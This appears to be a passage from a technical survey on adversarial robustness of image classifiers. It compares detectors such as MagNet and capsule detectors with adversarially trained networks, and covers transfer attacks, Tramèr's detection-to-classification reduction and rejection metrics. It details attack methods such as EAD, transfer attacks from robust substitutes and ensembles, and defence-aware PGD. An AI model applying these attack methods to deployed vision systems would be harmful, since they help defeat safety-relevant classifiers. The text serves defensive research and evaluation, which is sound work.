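The targeted attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST pictures and 100% of CIFAR-10 pictures. The average ℓ2 size of the change was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 when attacking the unprotected classifier. The 0.45 figure is still below 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. The attack used untuned settings, including the number of autoencoders, so a more careful attacker could probably use smaller changes.

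Carlini and Wagner trained the MagNet models themselves and had to rebuild the CIFAR-10 version from its published description. Any resulting differences from the original models are unlikely to explain the attack's 100% success rate. They advise designers who claim a defence is protected because the attacker lacks its exact weights to test it using a copy of the defence as the substitute model.

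A year later, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, got past MagNet without copying it. Their attacker had the undefended classifier and didn't know that MagNet existed. The attack, called EAD, adds one term to the CW attack:

minimise c · f(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + β‖x′ − x‖₁

Here f is the penalty when the image does not yet have the wrong label, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. Setting β = 0 gives CW. At each step, EAD restores any pixel it would have changed by β or less and shrinks the other changes by β. This leaves larger changes on fewer pixels.

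On MNIST, the best EAD setting went undetected on 90.2% of images, compared with 10% for CW. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 79.8% and 52%. MagNet's designers had tested it only against attacks that spread their changes differently from EAD.

Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen MagNet. On MNIST, adding two detectors that compare the classifier's outputs cut EAD's best undetected rate to 55.6%. Giving the autoencoders 256 filters per layer instead of three improved the defence against CW but weakened it against EAD. EAD's best undetected rate rose to 94.3% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. A larger autoencoder copies pictures more faithfully, and may also preserve more of the changes EAD makes to them.

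The comparison with CW isn't entirely even. On CIFAR-10, the most successful EAD setting made changes with an average ℓ2 norm of 0.805, over six times that of CW. Size alone doesn't explain EAD's success, though, because allowing CW to make larger changes on MNIST didn't make it more successful. The sizes given for MNIST can't all be right, since several ℓ1 norms are smaller than the ℓ2 norms of the same changes, which is impossible. Lu and colleagues also couldn't reproduce MagNet's published performance. Their version let through 52% of CW attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.3% in the original paper.

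### Adversarially trained classifiers

Transfer attacks that use ordinary substitute networks rarely change an adversarially trained classifier's predictions. Djilani and colleagues ran transfer attacks and white-box AutoAttack against the same ImageNet networks, both at a budget of 4/255. The table shows the percentage of pictures on which each attack changed the prediction. The transfer column gives the highest success rate among attacks that used a single ordinary substitute network and did not query the target.

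| Adversarially trained target | AutoAttack, white-box | Best transfer attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 2.27 | 20.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 2.92 | 16.05 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87 | 2.78 | 15.09 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 1.07 | 8.56 |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 1.14 | 8.65 |

The first three networks date from 2020 and use standard adversarial training. The last two are larger and were trained for longer on more varied data. The best of these transfer attacks succeeded about 90% of the time against an ordinary ResNet-50.

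Square Attack, which queries the target repeatedly and needs no substitute, succeeded five to nine times as often as the best transfer attack. This shows that the networks made many mistakes that attacks transferred from an ordinary substitute missed. The low figures in the transfer column therefore reflect the choice of substitute as well as the strength of the defence.

The results change when an adversarially trained substitute replaces the ordinary one. The next table shows success rates, in per cent, for GHOST, an attack that varies the connections inside one substitute to imitate several networks.

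| Target | Ordinary substitute | Robust substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 49.36 | 17.95 |
| Adversarially trained Swin-L | 0.53 | 8.16 |

A robust substitute made the attack much weaker against the ordinary network and 15 times stronger against the robust one. The usual explanation is that ordinary networks rely partly on faint patterns that people don't notice. An attack can fool them by changing those patterns, but a robust network has learned to ignore them. Djilani and colleagues found that switching to robust substitutes raised the success rate by an average of about 6.4 points across all the attacks and robust targets they tried.

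Fenaux and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger study of nine attacks and 181 networks, with defended networks taken from RobustBench and budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Against defended targets, attacks made on even the least effective defended substitute lowered average accuracy more than attacks made on ordinary substitutes, by 4.61 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.71 points on ImageNet. Against ordinary targets, ordinary substitutes did better, by 49.20 points on CIFAR-10 and 25.05 points on ImageNet.

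An attacker therefore gains by knowing whether the target is defended, and Fenaux and colleagues argue that an operator may benefit from keeping this secret. Secrecy gives a robust network little protection, because the attacker can submit two images, one computed on an ordinary substitute and one on a defended substitute. They also found that the defended substitute's degree of robustness mattered little, so the attacker doesn't need to find the most robust one. Published tests that use only ordinary substitutes can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

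*Defense That Attacks* (2025), which tested on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, also reports that robust networks block attacks from ordinary substitutes but are "surprisingly fragile" to attacks from other robust networks. It warns that each publicly released robust network gives attackers another strong substitute. It also claims that adversarial training makes attacks transfer better to other models in general, but the two larger comparisons contradict this for ordinary targets.

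Mixing a robust classifier with an ordinary one, as MixedNUTS does, can increase vulnerability to transfer attacks. Djilani and colleagues tested such a mixture that ranked near the top of RobustBench's ImageNet list, with a robust accuracy of 58.50%. Seven of their attacks succeeded more often against it than against networks with only standard adversarial training. They suggest this is because the ordinary classifier in the mixture resembles the networks attackers use as substitutes. Someone choosing such a mixture for its clean accuracy should test it separately against transfer attacks.

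### Training against public substitutes

If most attackers use public models, a defender can train against those models. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *PubDef* to defend against an attacker who can download any public model for the task but can't train one or send many queries.

PubDef works like adversarial training, except that the attacks come from fixed public networks instead of the network in training:

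minimise L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(f(x_adv,i), y)

Each x_adv,i is the picture after an attack computed on public substitute i, and πᵢ is the weight given to that attack. Picking one substitute at random for each training step worked about as well as anything more elaborate. Because the attacks don't depend on the weights of the network being trained, the defender can compute them once and store them. Over 50 epochs, this takes roughly half as long as adversarial training.

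The choice of public networks mattered more than their number. On CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues used four: one with ordinary training, one adversarially trained for ℓ∞ changes, one adversarially trained for ℓ2 changes, and one trained to withstand corruptions such as blur. Leaving out either of the last two lowered accuracy under attack by roughly 30 points. Using all 24 public networks instead of these four raised it by only about one point and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about the same amount.

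They then attacked the finished network with 11 algorithms run on each of the 24 public networks, 264 attacks in all, and reported its accuracy under the most successful one. The adversarially trained networks in the table were the most robust on RobustBench at the time among those with PubDef's architecture. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the best transfer attack |
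|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 68.8 | 32.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6 | 63.0 |

PubDef trained on PGD attacks from only three or four of the public networks, but it held up well against the rest. On CIFAR-10, the 260 attacks it hadn't seen lowered its worst-case accuracy by only 1.7 points.

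The ImageNet row also shows how badly adversarial training can do against a well-chosen substitute. The network is the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the earlier table, which has a white-box robust accuracy of 34.96% at 4/255. The best of the 264 transfer attacks reduced its accuracy to 36.2%, nearly as low as AutoAttack did with full access. The transfer attack may have had an advantage, though. The main text of *PubDef* doesn't state its budget for ImageNet, which may be larger than 4/255. The 12 robust substitutes also came from RobustBench, which lists this ResNet-50, so one of them may be a close relative of the target or even the same network.

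PubDef gives little or no protection when an attacker has more access. White-box PGD reduces its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack with 1,000 queries reduces it to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network. Adding random noise to the inputs raises PubDef's accuracy under Square Attack to 79.8%, about a percentage point higher than the adversarially trained network with the same noise, but lowers PubDef's clean accuracy to 88.9%.

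Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private substitute, using the target's answers as labels if necessary. The most worrying substitute would be a second network trained with PubDef. MagNet looked strong until someone attacked it using a copy, and the rules of this test exclude an attacker who does the same to PubDef. PubDef suits a service that keeps its weights secret, limits queries and can't accept a loss of clean accuracy, but not a model that runs on customers' devices, where someone can extract the weights.

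### Adding more substitutes

A perturbation fitted to one substitute may exploit a quirk of that network. If it has to fool many substitutes at once, it is more likely to exploit something they share with the target. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, compare this to training a classifier on more pictures so that it handles new ones better. Their attack minimises the average loss towards a chosen wrong label over T substitutes:

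minimise (1/T) Σᵢ L(fᵢ(x′), y), with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

They collected 64 ordinary networks with varied architectures and attacked 100 pictures at a budget of 8/255, with T ranging from 1 to 64. The success rate on other ordinary networks roughly followed

success rate = α log T + C

where α and C depend on the target. Each doubling of the number of substitutes therefore adds about the same number of points, until the rate nears 100%. Going from 1 to 64 takes six doublings, and another six would require 4,096 networks.

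Averaging the gradients of many ordinary networks makes them cancel out, and with enough networks the attack stops making progress. Liu and colleagues instead looked for directions on which the networks agree. The cancellation may help explain why ensembles did so little against PubDef. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the outputs of four networks at a time, and their best ensemble attack left accuracy at 91.7%, higher than the 88.6% under the best single substitute.

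The same trend held for defended targets. Using many substitutes raised the success rate by more than 20 points against two adversarially trained networks, roughly three or four points each time the number of substitutes doubled. The rate rose by more than 30 points against DiffPure, which cleans pictures with an image generator before classifying them.

Liu and colleagues conclude that adding substitutes can break adversarial training, but their evidence doesn't support that for current networks. Their two adversarially trained targets used methods from 2016 and 2017 that train on single-step attacks, whereas later networks train on multi-step PGD. For a modern target, the type of substitute seems to matter more than the number. Djilani and colleagues attacked the robust Swin-L with BASES, which combines several substitutes and uses queries to adjust their weights. The attack succeeded on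 1.26% of pictures with ten ordinary substitutes and 12.55% with robust ones, although one of the robust substitutes was nearly ideal for the attacker, a smaller Swin network trained with the same method as the target.

### Which defence loses more to a better substitute

Even when the model is kept secret, transfer attacks could do more damage to detectors than to adversarially trained models. A white-box attacker could make any change that a transfer attack makes within the budget, so the best white-box attack sets a limit on the damage. For the robust Swin-L, that limit is about 26% of predictions, as far as anyone has measured. For the 2019 capsule detector on SVHN, it is at least 97.5% of pictures. A better substitute model brings a transfer attack closer to the limit, which is near total failure for most detectors tested so far. The 2020 capsule detector may be an exception.

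In most of these measurements, transfer attacks weakened reconstruction more than adversarial training. Copying the defence took MagNet from stopping most attacks to stopping almost none. It also raised the undetected rate on MNIST from zero to 24.9% for CNN+CR and 8.9% for CNN+R. Robust substitutes raised success against adversarially trained ImageNet networks by an average of only 6.4 points. The capsule network lost only 2.4 points, but that was on MNIST, the dataset on which reconstruction works best.

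These figures come from different datasets and budgets, and the attack on MagNet had no fixed budget. No published study appears to have given one attacker equally good substitutes for both defences. A fair test on CIFAR-10 would use untargeted attacks at 8/255, with retrained copies of the detector and the adversarially trained classifier as the substitutes. An attack would count as successful only if the target accepted the picture and mislabelled it, and the test would report the detector's FPR alongside both results.

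## Comparing the two defences on one scale

Papers on detectors usually report an undetected rate, and papers on adversarial training report robust accuracy. Subtracting the undetected rate from 100% doesn't make the two comparable, because a detector also rejects some clean pictures and the classifier behind it mislabels others. Tramèr counts all of these failures in one measure, robust accuracy with detection. At a budget ε, this is the share of test pictures for which the defence accepts and correctly labels the clean version and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. An adversarially trained classifier never rejects anything, so its robust accuracy with detection equals its robust accuracy.

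### Converting a detector's results

A picture can fail in three ways. The classifier may mislabel the clean version, the detector may flag the clean version, or some altered version may get a wrong label and pass the detector. The share of pictures that fail can't exceed the sum of those three shares, which gives Tramèr's conversion:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (FPR + false negative rate + clean error)

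The undetected rate can serve as the false negative rate for the capsule detector that Qin and colleagues tested in 2019. On MNIST, an untargeted PGD attack not designed to evade the detector gives 100 − 0.6 − 5 − 0 = 94.4%. The reconstructive attack, R-PGD, gives 100 − 0.6 − 5 − 37.9 = 56.5%. The table shows the same calculation for all three datasets, in per cent, at an FPR of 5%.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Clean error | Undetected, PGD | Undetected, R-PGD | Robust accuracy with detection, PGD | Robust accuracy with detection, R-PGD |
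|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 37.9 | 94.4 | 56.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 9.6 | 51 | 75.5 | 34.4 | 9.9 |
| SVHN, 0.1 | 10.7 | 68 | 97.5 | 16.3 | 0 |

On SVHN the failures under R-PGD add up to 113.2%, so subtracting them from 100% leaves nothing. The sum exceeds 100% because the conversion counts some pictures more than once. A picture that the classifier mislabels when clean usually counts in the undetected rate too, and the detector may also flag it. On clean MNIST digits, the capsule network mislabels 0.6%, but only 0.2% are both mislabelled and accepted. Counting only that 0.2% as clean errors would raise the 94.4% to 94.8%.

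Every undetected attack is a failure, so the true figure cannot be lower than the undetected rate. This limits the effect that overcounting can have. Under R-PGD, the true figure is between 56.5% and 62.1% on MNIST, between 9.9% and 24.5% on Fashion-MNIST, and between 0% and 2.5% on SVHN.

These ranges hold only for the attack Qin and colleagues ran, and a stronger attack would lower both ends. Gu and colleagues' vote attack went undetected on 86.1% of Fashion-MNIST pictures. If their network had the same clean error, the 9.9% would disappear.

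### Adversarial training at the same budgets

In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained a small convolutional network on MNIST. Its robust accuracy was 89.7% under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3, close to the 89.3% of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network under repeated PGD. Even the top of the capsule detector's range, 62.1%, is more than 27 points below both.

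Anyone who used the defence-unaware result would wrongly reach the opposite conclusion, because 94.4% is higher than 89.7%.

The other two datasets allow only a rough comparison, because RobustBench doesn't rank networks on them. On SVHN, Gu and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept a robust accuracy of 36.05% at a budget of 0.047, about half the 0.1 that Qin and colleagues used. The ResNet-18 would do worse at 0.1, so the result doesn't show which defence is better at that budget, although the capsule detector's result is already close to the worst possible.

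The 2020 capsule detector does far better. Its classifier mislabels 7.4% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and 28.9% of attacked pictures went undetected at an FPR of 5% and a budget of 8/255, which converts to 58.7%. A large adversarially trained network from the same year reached 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with it, so the detector looked competitive. However, its figure comes from targeted attacks that its own designers wrote, while the adversarially trained classifiers were tested with AutoAttack, which is much harder. The current record for adversarial training is 73.71%.

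### A detector at ε gives a classifier at ε/2

Tramèr uses two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10 to show how hard it is to judge a detector. One is that a classifier has a robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255, and the other is that a detector has a robust accuracy with detection of 90% at 8/255. Tramèr proves that the two claims are equivalent, apart from the computation involved. Most researchers would doubt the first, because the best classifier available at the time reached about 79%, but the second sounds more plausible because detection seems easier.

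Suppose someone has a detector that passes on picture x at budget ε. The following procedure turns it into a classifier for any input x̂:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output that picture's label.
3. If the search finds nothing, output a random label.

This classifier is correct on every x̂ within ε/2 of x, for the following reasons:

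- If the detector accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x and the detector never accepts such a picture with a wrong label.
- If the detector rejects x̂, the search finds at least one accepted picture. The clean picture x is within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts it.
- The search may find some other accepted picture, x′, instead. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′, which is ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector therefore labels x′ correctly too.

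If the detector's guarantee covers changes of up to 8/255, the attacker facing the new classifier may change each value by up to 4 levels. The search may change each value by up to 4 more, so it stays within the 8 levels of the original that the guarantee covers. The new classifier also gets at least as many clean pictures right as the detector did, because it copies every label the detector gives.

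Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver gets a string such as 010 or 011 and detects the error because the string isn't a valid message. To correct the error, the receiver picks the nearest valid message. This works if one digit of 000 flips, since 010 is still closest to 000, but not if two flip, since 011 is closer to 111. A code can detect about twice as many errors as it can correct. In Tramèr's proof, clean pictures correspond to valid messages and the perturbation corresponds to noise.

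The classifier is far too slow to use because it would have to search up to about 10²⁹³¹ pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and each can take up to nine levels when the search extends 4 levels in either direction. A gradient search is faster but may miss the pictures that the detector would accept.

Some known limits on classifiers therefore also apply to detectors. Other researchers have proved that on certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some budget ε. A detector on such a task must then have low robust accuracy with detection at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.) Results showing that robust classification needs more training data also carry over to detectors.

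### The converse and its price

A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can also be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. On an input x̂, the detector runs the classifier and then searches within ε/2 of x̂ for any picture that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise it outputs the classifier's label for x̂.

Take a clean picture x that the classifier labels correctly everywhere within ε/2. The detector accepts x, because the search finds no other label. Now suppose an attacker finds an x̂ within ε of x that the detector accepts with a wrong label. Every picture within ε/2 of x̂ must then have that wrong label. But the picture halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier would have to give it both the right label and the wrong one. No such x̂ can exist. (The proof needs a halfway picture, which the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms both provide.)

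Turning a classifier into a detector lowers clean accuracy, because the detector rejects every clean picture that lies within ε/2 of a change of label, even if the classifier would have labelled it correctly. The detector's clean accuracy therefore equals the classifier's robust accuracy. A classifier that is 79% robust at 4/255 yields a detector that is 79% robust at 8/255 but fails to accept and correctly label 21% of clean pictures. Turning a detector into a slow classifier does not lower clean accuracy in this way.

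Together, the two results let us estimate how much robustness a defence can gain by rejecting inputs. The adversarially trained classifier that Tramèr used as a benchmark was 79% robust at 4/255 and 59% robust at 10/255, which suggests about 66% at 8/255. With that classifier and unlimited computation, a defence that can reject inputs could gain roughly 13 points against attacks at 8/255, but it would also raise false alarms.

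Palumbo and colleagues tried a practical version that replaced the exhaustive search with PGD and searched only within ε/4. On MNIST, adding this test to an adversarially trained classifier raised the measured figure from 89.7% to 96.8%. On CIFAR-10, the classifier alone reached 44.8%. One table in the paper lists 63.4% for the version that rejects, but another lists 45.8% for an adversarially trained model with rejection under the same kind of attack. If the lower figure is right, rejection gained about one percentage point.

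### Fourteen detectors that claimed too much

The slow classifier lets a reader check a detector's results without attacking the detector. The reader can convert the results to robust accuracy with detection at ε and compare that figure with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at ε/2. If the detector's figure is much higher, its designers have implicitly claimed a breakthrough in robust classification, but more likely their attacks were too weak.

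Tramèr applied this conversion to 14 published detectors. Most had reported false positive and false negative rates, so he could convert their results directly. For example, Raghuram and colleagues' 2021 detector had a clean error of 5% on CIFAR-10, a false positive rate of up to 20% and a false negative rate of up to 19%, which converts to a robust accuracy of 56%. He left out detectors that reported only an AUC.

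The table shows all 16 claims, in per cent. Two of the detectors appear on two datasets each.

| Dataset | Norm | Detector's budget ε | Robust accuracy with detection, at least | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 98 | 94 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 4.2 | 99 | 72 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 8.9 | 74 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 1.7 | 90 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 2.7 | 43 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 2.9 | 75 | 30 |
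| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 4.0 | 56 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 96 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 66 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 20/255 | 81 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 26/255 | 80 | 44 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 1.0 | 67 | 54 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 68 | 55 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 30 | 55 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 10/255 | 76 | 30 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 26/255 | 7 | 5 |

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known. Miller and colleagues claimed 75% for their 2019 detector at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that budget, 1.45. Because the conversion overcounts errors, the designers' claims may have been stronger than the table shows.

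The MNIST claim at a budget of 8.9 cannot be true. An attacker with that budget can often submit a clean digit of another class, which the detector has to accept, so no detector can succeed on both digits.

A detector that fails the check could still have correct results, because the implied classifier is very slow and slow classifiers might be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts this, because robustness seems to be limited more by training data than by computation. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training pictures but fails on new ones, and the slow classifier uses no more training data than the detector.

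That argument is a little weaker now that computation can be used to generate synthetic pictures for training. But by Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of 10³⁰ operations, replacing real data this way still takes a very large amount of computation.

### Rechecking the survey

The classifiers in Tramèr's table date from 2021 or earlier, and better ones could have made some of the claims believable. For four of the 12 detectors, they haven't:

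- The CIFAR-10 claims of 81% and 80% need a classifier that robust at 10/255 and 13/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network reaches about 74% at 8/255, and accuracy can't rise as the budget grows.
- The claim of 96% at 4/255 is higher than the same network's accuracy on clean pictures, 93.68%.
- The ImageNet claim of 76% needs a classifier that robust at 5/255. Adding the 11.4-point improvement that Wang reported to the 62.12% at the top of Bunzel's survey gives 73.5% at the smaller budget of 4/255.

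The claimed results for another four detectors were all at least 24 points above the best classifier. Those claims involve either MNIST or ℓ2 budgets larger than 0.5, the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark, so RobustBench offers no direct comparison. The CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 has risen only about seven points from the 66.6% that Palumbo and colleagues cited in 2023, so these gaps have probably not closed.

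The gaps for the other four were between 2 and 13 points, and newer adversarial training may well have closed some of them. It can almost certainly now match the 68% claimed on ImageNet at 2/255 too, but the 96% claim on CIFAR-10 was for the same detector.

### The check applied to a 2025 detector

The conversion can also be applied to the published figures for RLT, the 2025 detector from Yun and colleagues that tries to recover early hidden features from later ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its classifier has a clean error of 7.5%, and the detector missed AutoAttack on 11.1% of pictures at an FPR of 5%. That gives 100 − 7.5 − 5 − 11.1 = 76.4%, so RLT passes because its result is below Tramèr's 79% benchmark at 4/255.

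The same paper's AUC of 0.9999 against AutoAttack would lead to a different answer. With an AUC that high, at most 0.2% of attacks escape detection at an FPR of 5%, which implies a figure of at least 87.3%. This is well above 79% and about level with what the record network probably achieves at 4/255, if its accuracy falls about as fast as the older classifier's did as the perturbation budget grows. A reader who knew only the AUC would have good reason to ask for more evidence.

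Passing the check is no evidence that a detector works. Under the defence-aware attack that got 79.3% of correctly labelled pictures past RLT, the conversion gives only about 14%. Raising the FPR to 50% cuts the undetected rate to 31.5% but leaves the converted figure at about 13%, because the extra false alarms cancel the gain.

The CIFAR-10 detector that passed Tramèr's check, by Roth and colleagues, did no better. Qin and colleagues note that a later attack cut its detection rate from the published 99% to less than 2%.

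### Certified defences

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget will succeed, so weak attacks can't explain their results. Tramèr compared a certified classifier from 2020 with a certified detector from 2021, both on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets.

| Detector's budget | Certified robust accuracy with detection | Classifier's budget | Certified robust accuracy |
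|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

The detector handles about twice the budget at nearly the same accuracy, as the theorem would predict. It is also fast, unlike the detector in the proof of the converse.

The match is suggestive, but two pairs of numbers could agree partly by chance. The theorem is also less informative about certified defences. Given unlimited time, anyone can certify an ordinary classifier by checking every picture within the budget, so it wouldn't be surprising if a slow classifier had a better certificate than the best fast one.

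### Who pays for a rejection

Robust accuracy with detection counts a rejected attack as a complete success, however small the change to the input. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that this can reward a nearly useless detector. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign, a person may have to take over, even though the classifier could have read the sign.

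CCAT, for example, trains a classifier to assign low confidence to attacked pictures and rejects any picture with low confidence. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, it rejects only 1.82% of clean digits and has a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50%. Yet for 99.30% of the digits, some change no larger than 0.02 makes it reject the picture. An attacker who wants to stop the system from working rather than fool it would succeed almost every time.

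Chen and colleagues propose reporting robust accuracy as a curve instead of a single number. The curve varies a fraction α from 0 to 1 and counts a rejection as an error if the change to the picture is no larger than αε. At α = 0, only rejections of clean pictures count as errors, which gives robust accuracy with detection. At α = 1, every rejection within the budget ε counts as an error, which gives ordinary robust accuracy.

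They also extend Tramèr's converse to the whole curve, for tasks with two classes. Their detector rejects any input within δε of a change of label, and it is at least as accurate at α as the underlying classifier is at a budget of

ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}

The best choice of δ makes the two terms equal, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. This is Tramèr's ε/2 at α = 0 and rises to ε at α = 1, where rejection brings no advantage. A detector's advantage therefore shrinks steadily as more needless rejections count as errors. For a budget of 8/255, if rejecting changes of up to 2/255 counts as an error, the builder needs a classifier robust at 5/255 instead of 4/255.

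### Questions the theorem leaves open

The biggest gap in this comparison is computation. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task for which a very robust classifier exists but, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn one. Tramèr points out that the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient detector, because the detector would imply only a slow classifier. The task is artificial, and people recognise ordinary photographs quickly and robustly, so image classification probably isn't hard in this way.

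Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study attackers and defenders with limited computation. Their attackers may submit any input, not only slightly altered ones. A defence can succeed by flagging attacks at a different rate from natural inputs. They say Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply in this setting.

For any classification task that can be learned efficiently enough, there is provably an attack that fools every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's resources, a defence that withstands every attacker with less than roughly the square root of the defender's resources, or both. The proof doesn't settle which exists for photographs.

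They also construct a task with many valid answers per question on which, under cryptographic assumptions, extra computation after seeing the input provably helps the defender. Detection may be harder than correction on tasks of that kind. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports that the two are equivalent in classification, where there are few possible answers, but cites a proof that detection is strictly harder for some generative tasks.

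So far, spending more computation on each input hasn't helped image classifiers much in practice. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 study of defences that adapt to each input. Under attacks designed for them, none improved on fixed defences, and all of them needed more computation.

The theorem also doesn't cover patch attacks, which make unlimited changes to a small area. The proof needs a measure of size that obeys the triangle inequality, and the size of a patch doesn't. Two patches in opposite corners of a picture can each be small, but no patch of twice the size covers both. A detector that handles patches of a given size therefore doesn't imply a classifier that handles patches half as large.

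The proof also doesn't cover attackers who can only transfer attacks from substitute models. On MNIST, R-PGD transferred from a retrained copy went undetected by the capsule detector on 2.4% of pictures, which converts to 92.0%. But the proof requires the detector to be right about every picture within the budget, since the slow classifier's search could reach any of them. The white-box results show that many of those pictures fool the detector, even though a transfer attacker rarely finds them. A high figure against transfer attacks therefore implies nothing about robust classification, and the plausibility check can't test that figure.

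Palumbo and colleagues got their best result with their full defence, which retrains the classifier on the unlabelled test pictures before answering and rejects inputs near a change of label. It scored 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which they note is below the 79% limit from Tramèr's check. But the defender retrains with private randomness, so the attacker has to work with copies and never sees the final weights. When Palumbo and colleagues dropped the test pictures from the training, the score fell only to 72.5%. Much of the improvement over the 45.8% for a fixed model with rejection may therefore come from hiding the weights.

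## Combining a detector with adversarial training

As with Palumbo and colleagues' score, the source of any gain is uncertain when a defence adds a detector to adversarial training. If the combination does better than a robust classifier alone, the gain may come from the detector, the adversarial training, or an attack that ignored part of the system.

Testing an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one, each with and without the detector, can separate the effect of the detector from that of adversarial training. All four measurements need the same perturbation budget, the same false positive rate and an attacker who knows about the whole system.

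### Training the detector on attacks aimed at it

Detectors that learn from a fixed set of attacks tend to miss new ones. *GAT* (2019) therefore trained its detectors with a min-max objective, in which the attack adapts as the detector learns. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, did the same with attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. Their method, RADAR, leaves the classifier f unchanged and trains only the detector's weights, φ:

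min_φ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} ( L_CE(f(x + δ), y) + L_BCE(g_φ(x + δ), adv) ) ]

L_CE is high when the classifier gives a wrong label, and L_BCE is high when the detector g takes an attacked picture for a clean one. Because adding two goals together can waste the attacker's budget, Lapid and colleagues used Orthogonal-PGD for the inner maximum. Each training step has three parts:

1. Take a batch of 32 clean pictures.
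2. Attack the classifier and the current detector together, using 100 steps and a budget of 16/255.
3. Train the detector to tell the 32 clean pictures from their 32 attacked versions.

They tested six detectors on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 ImageNet classes. Each detector was a complete image network with the same architecture as the classifier it protected. The detectors first learned to recognise ordinary PGD attacks almost perfectly, then trained with RADAR for 20 epochs. The table gives the average percentage of defence-aware attacks that succeeded and went undetected at an FPR of 5%.

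| Dataset | Orthogonal, before RADAR | Selective, before RADAR | Orthogonal, after RADAR | Selective, after RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84 | 85 | 1 | 2 |
| SVHN | 98 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 98 | 99 | 0 | 0 |

The classifiers contributed almost nothing to this result, since their accuracy under PGD was at most 6% and usually below 0.5%. If the gain is real, it therefore comes from training the detector on defence-aware attacks.

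There are good reasons to doubt that the detectors would withstand other attacks. Lapid and colleagues tested them only with PGD, Orthogonal-PGD and the selective version. The detectors had trained on the first two, and the third is closely related. The step size was 0.03, nearly half the budget, so the attack could make only coarse changes, which the detectors may have learned to recognise.

The attacks also became less successful as the budget grew. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the defence stopped 99.2% of attacks at a budget of 0.01 and 99.8% at 8/255 (about 0.031). A competent attack can't do worse with a larger budget. Lapid and colleagues found that after RADAR, the attacker's loss levelled off early and at a high value. They interpreted this as robustness, but an attack stuck on uninformative gradients would produce the same pattern.

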